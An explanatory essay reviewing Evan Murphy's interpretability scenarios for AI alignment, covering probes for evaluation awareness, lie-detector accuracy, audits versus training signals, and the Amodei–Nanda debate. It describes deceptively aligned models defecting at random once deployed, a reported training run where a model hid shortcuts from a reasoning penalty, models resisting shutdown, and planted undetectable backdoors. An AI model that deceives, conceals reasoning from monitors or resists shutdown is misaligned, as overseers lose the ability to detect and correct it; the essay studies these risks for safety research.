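The scenario is a poor fit for the conversational assistants in use in 2026. Companies train them on huge amounts of human writing and on judgments about which answers people prefer, and an assistant that couldn't work out what its user meant would be nearly useless. In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant expected that training on human text and video would be much more likely to produce human models than training in a computer-generated world. The most relevant use for assistants is one Murphy mentions for the strong version, checking that a model lacks specific knowledge it doesn't need, such as a sophisticated understanding of human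 cognitive biases. Even this knowledge may be hard to separate from what an assistant does need, since a good maths tutor has to know the mistakes children tend to make.

### Whether a model can tell training from deployment

In Scenario 7, people can read what a model believes about how training differs from deployment. Hubinger's 2019 essay describes two uses for this. Suppose the tutor has learned that real pupils sometimes log off mid-sentence and that the simulated pupils in training never do. The company could deploy the tutor only where pupils don't log off mid-sentence, so that it can't tell it has been released. Or the company could train the tutor until it expects the same behaviour from both kinds of pupil, which would make it "forget" the difference.

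Either method could provide an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) guarantee, which means roughly that every case in deployment is another draw from the same pool as the training cases. A deceptive tutor can't wait until its release to misbehave if it has no way to tell when it has been released.

The first method doesn't make training more expensive, but it could severely limit what the system is good for. Murphy's passage on competitiveness twice says developers would avoid environments that are "indistinguishable" from training to the AI, which seems to be a slip, since the argument only makes sense if they avoid *distinguishable* ones. The second method costs more to train and may let developers use the system more widely. It also trains the model against a reading of its beliefs, so the model might learn to produce false readings.

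Random defection survives both methods. A tutor that can't tell training from deployment can still misbehave once in a while and hope that it happens to be in deployment at the time. Hubinger works out how much protection an i.i.d. guarantee gives against rare misbehaviour. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably in all *N* steps of training, and developers start out considering every possible rate of misbehaviour equally likely. The chance that it misbehaves at least once in *M* steps of deployment is then

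*M* / (*N* + *M* + 1).

After a million clean training steps, the risk is about 1% over 10,000 steps of deployment and about 50% over a million. The risk is almost the same, at *M* / (*N* + *M*) for *N* training steps and *M* deployment steps, if a deceptive model picks its rate of defection to maximise its chance of getting through training and then defecting. So the guarantee is reassuring only when deployment is much shorter than training, which is unlikely for a successful product. The risk is much lower if a disaster takes several bad actions instead of one, but higher if the model saves its defections for the moments that matter most.

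### Models that recognise a test

Researchers have made some progress on a related ability, evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested and not in real use. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models asked whether they were being tested and changed their answers accordingly, with a stronger effect in larger models. Some of that work found that models were more deceptive with benchmark-style prompts than in natural conversations. A deceptively aligned model should do the opposite, since it would try to look good in tests. The result is therefore better evidence that tests can misrepresent a model's normal behaviour than that models are hiding a goal.

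A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies this in six models whose weights anyone can download, with 7 billion to 49 billion parameters. The researchers use probes to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates evaluations from natural conversations. Another language model scores how aware of the evaluation the tested model seems, based only on what it writes. The researchers can also "steer" the tested model towards or away from treating a conversation as a test by adding a multiple of the direction to its internal activity.

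*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports on probes in 35 open-weight models from seven families. The probe that best separated evaluation from deployment was at a median of 0.46 of the way through a model's layers, and very few models had their best probe in the second half. The researchers think that models process evaluation cues early and then turn them into features for the task at hand. Changing behaviour was harder than reading the signal, and required strong steering across several layers in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families.

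These results are encouraging for the part of Scenario 7 where developers read the model's beliefs, but less so for the part where they remove the difference between training and deployment. A probe can show that a model treats one prompt as a test, but Scenario 7 requires a full account of what the model thinks distinguishes training from deployment. A probe that recognises ordinary benchmark questions might not find a rule about the factors of RSA-2048.

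### Which scenarios contain which

Murphy says that one scenario "subsumes" another if achieving the first would also provide the second. He describes these relations:

| If researchers achieve | they also get | because |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 2, strong version | Scenario 3 (lie detection) | a model's instrumental goals show whether it is being honest |
| Scenario 2, either version | Scenario 4 (myopia) | a model's goal shows whether it cares about later rewards |
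| Scenario 3 | Scenario 4 | myopic and non-myopic debaters react differently to questions about their goals |
| Scenario 5 (beliefs about observations) | Scenario 4 | developers can find and penalise beliefs that would lead the model to pursue later rewards |
| Scenario 3, with a myopic model | Scenario 2, strong version | the model has a reason to reveal its goals |
| Scenario 3, with a non-myopic model | Scenario 2, weak version | this works only if one debater reveals the goal they share |

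Some of these links are stronger than others. The tools in the weak version of Scenario 2 can read only the goals of agents, so they can't show that a model driven by a collection of habits is myopic. The link from Scenario 3 to Scenario 4 is only as strong as the debate example.

Scenarios 2, 3 and 5 all lead to Scenario 4, so Ngo's doubt about myopic agents affects those scenarios too. The links also conflict with Murphy's ranking. If Scenario 5 provides everything in Scenario 4, it must be at least as hard to achieve, yet he ranks it as more attainable.

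## How likely are the scenarios, and what do critics say?

Murphy does not give a probability for any of the seven scenarios. An estimate would depend heavily on a scenario's exact details, and he expected reader feedback to change those details and perhaps the list itself, so he decided to wait until both had settled. He also wanted to work out the intermediate steps first. He hoped to eventually combine the probabilities into one estimate of how likely interpretability research is to go well, given enough money and talent.

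Little of that feedback was public. As of April 2026, Murphy's LessWrong profile listed the post with 58 points and no comments. Most of the recorded reactions are ones he credits in the post, many from people who read drafts.

The probabilities would also be hard to combine because the scenarios aren't independent. According to Murphy's analysis, achieving Scenario 1, 2, 3 or 5 would also let people verify that a model is myopic, which is Scenario 4. The chance of achieving at least one of the first five is therefore the same as the chance of achieving Scenario 4. Suppose, for example, that each of the five has a 30% chance. The chance of achieving at least one would then be 30%, but treating them as independent would give 83%.

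Murphy offers his rough ordering and a few remarks, but no probabilities. He thinks fully understanding any network is "not impossible", and that just detecting whether a model contains a model of humans "seems quite achievable". He also cites two scores from a survey based on Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, in which researchers rated possible benefits of interpretability out of 10. Eliciting latent knowledge got 4.0, from only three voters. Evidence about threat models, that is, about whether feared failures such as inner misalignment really happen, got 7.1.

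Murphy points out that the voters were probably not imagining a field with plenty of money and talent, and that the question about latent knowledge didn't include lie detection as a method. The scores also reflect how much a benefit matters, so they are not probabilities. Nanda called his own discussion group's ratings "very off-the-cuff hot takes".

### General reasons for hope and doubt

One of Murphy's reasons for hope comes from Quintin Pope, who compared interpretability with the neuroscience of the 1960s. Neuroscientists made impressive progress then with far worse access to the brain than researchers have to neural networks. Researchers can see every weight in a network, try any input, and sometimes search the training data. Murphy adds that brain-scan lie detectors have improved somewhat, although they are still far from reliable. He
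 argues that reading a network should be much easier than reading a brain.

Researchers can rerun a model with only one thing changed, which nobody can do with a human brain. Nanda, who by 2025 ran Google DeepMind's interpretability team, gave an example of this advantage in an interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Researchers can ask a model which sport Babe Ruth played, then replace the activity in one part of the network with activity from the same question about Michael Jordan. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part probably carries the relevant knowledge.

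Murphy also pointed to early results. Researchers had reverse-engineered substantial parts of early vision models, and Meng and colleagues (2022) had apparently located and edited individual facts in a language model. After they changed the location of the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model also gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. Murphy took this as evidence that people can find and modify at least some of a model's knowledge at about the level of abstraction they would want.

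That evidence now looks weaker. Nanda told Wiblin that the edit seems to add a very strong new record without removing the old one. If someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks where Barack Obama was born, the edited model may answer Rome. Nanda still thinks the work showed that models have a rich internal picture of the world, but it is a poor basis for expecting precise control over what a model knows. He was more positive about a small working example of microscope AI, in which Lisa Schut and Been Kim extracted new strategic concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

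Murphy's other reasons are that even partial progress tends to help many kinds of alignment research, and that the field has support from people who disagree about almost everything else, such as Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI risk, called Chris Olah's work exceptional but expected Olah to get "far too little done far too late". Murphy recognises that people could take this as a reason to give up or to spend more. Broad support is better evidence that success would be valuable than that it is likely.

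His reasons for doubt mostly concern what happens as models become more capable:

- One neuron can carry several unrelated meanings. Developers could try to train networks in which each neuron has only one, but these might not be competitive.
- Advanced AI may think in concepts that are alien to people.
- Developers often release new kinds of network before anyone has studied them, so interpretability researchers are usually behind.
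- Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that, for certain kinds of network, someone can plant a backdoor that no efficient method will find, even with full access to the network.
- An advanced AI may hide its thinking from the tools. Murphy thinks even a friendly one might do so, to stop people from changing its goals.

The comparison with neuroscience is limited because a model might try to hide its reasoning from inspectors, a problem that researchers recording from brains with electrodes in the 1960s did not face. Murphy therefore wants inspections to start early in training. He also considers rewarding models for staying readable, though they might learn to game the reward.

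Scenario 2 has a further problem if advanced models are not mesa-optimizers. In a later discussion collected in *All of Evan R. Murphy's Comments + Replies*, another researcher told Murphy that a model limited to 10<sup>15</sup> calculations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans, so training should favour rules of thumb over search.

Finally, better interpretability could speed up AI progress in general, because people who understand a network can also improve it. Murphy lists this as a risk but shares Olah's view that if interpretability greatly boosts capabilities, it will probably boost safety more. Some readers of Nanda's list disagree, and one considers a better understanding of models across machine learning a bad outcome because it could speed up AI progress.

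### Would a 99% lie detector be enough?

Murphy says that a lie detector with 99% accuracy would be an impressive achievement, but that the remaining 1% might be too great a risk. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model makes 10,000 statements and 100 of them are lies. The detector is right 99% of the time on lies and truths alike:

| | Lies | Truths |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | 99 | 99 |
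| Detector raises no alarm | 1 | 9,801 |

Half of the alarms are false, but this is manageable because people can check all 198 flagged statements. The missed lie is a worse problem because it is among the 9,802 statements that the detector did not flag, and it might be the model's answer to a question about its goals. The 99% is also an average over lies that researchers already knew about when they tested the detector, which would not include a lie about a hidden goal.

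Nathan Helm-Burger asked Murphy whether partial success might be enough, perhaps by combining several imperfect tools. Murphy left the question open. In the invented example, the answer depends mainly on whether the tools miss the same lies. If a second 99% detector made its mistakes independently of the first, only one lie in 10,000 would get past both, and the chance of catching all 100 lies would be 99%. False alarms would rise from 99 to about 197. But two detectors built from the same examples seem quite likely to miss the same kind of lie, in which case the second would add almost nothing. Murphy's own suggestion of combining a good lie detector with a tool that detects human modelling is more promising in this respect because the two tools look for different things.

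An imperfect detector could also help persuade people. Murphy thinks that solid evidence of AI deception, together with the lack of a reliable way to detect it, would make a coordinated response easier. He cites the 7.1 score here. He suggests that developers could then turn to myopic agents or microscope AI, though both would also need very good interpretability tools.

### Audits and training signals

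Developers can use a reading of a model's internals to audit the model before deciding whether to release it. They can also use the reading in training, by penalising the model whenever the reading is bad. Several of Murphy's scenarios involve this second use. For example, developers would probably include lie detection in training in Scenario 3, and would train against human modelling in Scenario 6.

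The danger is that a model can avoid the penalty by doing the bad thing in a way the tool doesn't detect, instead of stopping. Google reported a case in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

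This result concerns written reasoning, so it applies to internal readings only by analogy. A model can take a shortcut without writing about it, but some internal activity must still produce the shortcut, which might make internal readings harder to evade. But a tool detects only the patterns its makers know about, and training might replace those patterns with others. The experiment still shows that a falling penalty is weak evidence of better behaviour.

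Audits mostly avoid this problem, but Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that they achieve much by themselves. In a comment under *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, he argues that if an audit correctly finds that a model is safe, the model would have been safe without the audit. If the audit finds that the model is deadly, the developer doesn't release it, but a less careful developer makes the same mistake and causes the catastrophe anyway.

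Shah thinks an audit could still help by convincing other people of the danger, but only if they were uncertain about the risk beforehand, the evidence convinced most of them, and the time gained made a difference. A training signal only requires that the model would otherwise have become deceptive and that the tool prevents this. Shah acknowledges that the probability of each condition matters as well as their number, and that developers could use one tool in training and another for a final audit.

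His argument leaves out the possibility that the developer finds a problem and fixes it. Another commenter replied that the developer can do this only if they understand what went wrong. Training a new model with the same method will probably produce the same fault, which makes the retraining loop in Scenario 2 look less promising.

Murphy defended audits in the same discussion. He imagined that every major lab has the tools and uses them routinely. A lab with a big enough lead could then try again after a failed audit, or it could warn the others that a certain way of training keeps producing unsafe models. Shah agreed, and Murphy realised he had read the original comment as more hostile to audits than it was. In March 2023 Shah added that he had understated the value of audits, because rivals may worry less about a developer known to audit its models deeply, and so be less likely to race.

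I doubt it's safe to assume the labs would cooperate. Another commenter doubted it too, and expected people to ignore any warning short of a clear plan to kill many people. Developers might even train against the warning until it went away, then release the model. The audit would no longer be an independent check, because they would have used it as a training signal.

### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's doubts

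Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the best-known case for hope in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants a check-up for AI, like an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding lies, power-seeking and other problems, and would bet strongly on getting it within five to ten years. Recent progress in tracing a model's reasoning convinced him. Researchers can now see steps that they couldn't see a year earlier. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, they can watch "Dallas" activate "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

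Amodei acknowledges that much work remains. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, which would make this at most about 3% of the total. He also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, long before the end of his five to ten years. He proposes more research, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. The controls might give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of it to work on interpretability, though by his own dates this would cover only part of the gap.

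Nanda responded in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that he used to consider interpretability a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive model could fake its outputs much more easily than its internal computations. He now thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Even if models couldn't hide anything, superposition and errors in the tools would prevent very confident conclusions. By high reliability he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doesn't expect any current method to provide this for an AI far smarter than people.

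Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, since it may catch things that other methods miss. But he wouldn't necessarily try it first. When models resisted being shut down in one experiment, his colleague Sen Rajamanoharan simply read their written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish their maths problems. When they were told that allowing the shutdown mattered more, they stopped resisting entirely. Nanda told Wiblin that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal to seeing a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal".

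The two disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthropic's goal for 2027 is that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems", and Nanda would welcome that too. Both forecasts fall far short of the perfect tools in Murphy's scenarios. In the 2026 audits, investigators usually missed a planted motive even with a new tool for reading it, which so far fits Nanda's expectations better.

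*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) is more critical. It argues that interpretability is particularly unpromising against deceptive alignment, though its author later conceded that calling the detection of deception "out of reach" was a little too strong. It also argues that people should choose the best method for each purpose instead of hoping that one field will serve them all. This fairly challenges Murphy's claim that the variety of benefits is a reason for optimism. It is a weaker objection to his main argument, which is about inner alignment, unless some other method would work better for inner alignment.

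None of these three essays addresses Murphy's scenarios. The 2023 critique targets Nanda's list, and Nanda's essay targets the kind of argument Amodei makes. Shah did argue with Murphy directly, but in about March 2022, before the post came out.

### Scenario X

Murphy's "Scenario X", which he credits to discussions with Nick Turner, covers breakthroughs that nobody can foresee. Researchers understand very little about what it means for an AI to "know" something or to have "goals", and a clearer understanding might lead to new ways to align AI. He expects later work to refute some of the proposals he analysed and to add new ones. Since interpretability would help so many of the current proposals, he thinks it will probably help the new ones too.

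This is plausible, but supporters of almost any basic research could say something similar. Funders would need to compare interpretability with other fields to decide where to put money, and Murphy says he would like to see such a comparison.

Murphy also lists more specific possibilities he had no time to investigate. One is a sign of deceptive alignment. A deceptive model has to look for chances to defect as well as do its task, so it should use more computation than an honest model doing the same task. Another is a way to see which facts most affect a model's decisions. Donald Hobson suggested telling a model about the secure box it runs in, never giving it a problem that requires this information, and shutting it down if the box's design influences its decisions.

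Nanda's pessimistic forecast is about research by humans, but he doesn't feel able to predict what huge numbers of AI researchers would discover. They might make interpretability far more reliable, or they might find that another approach to safety is a better use of their time.
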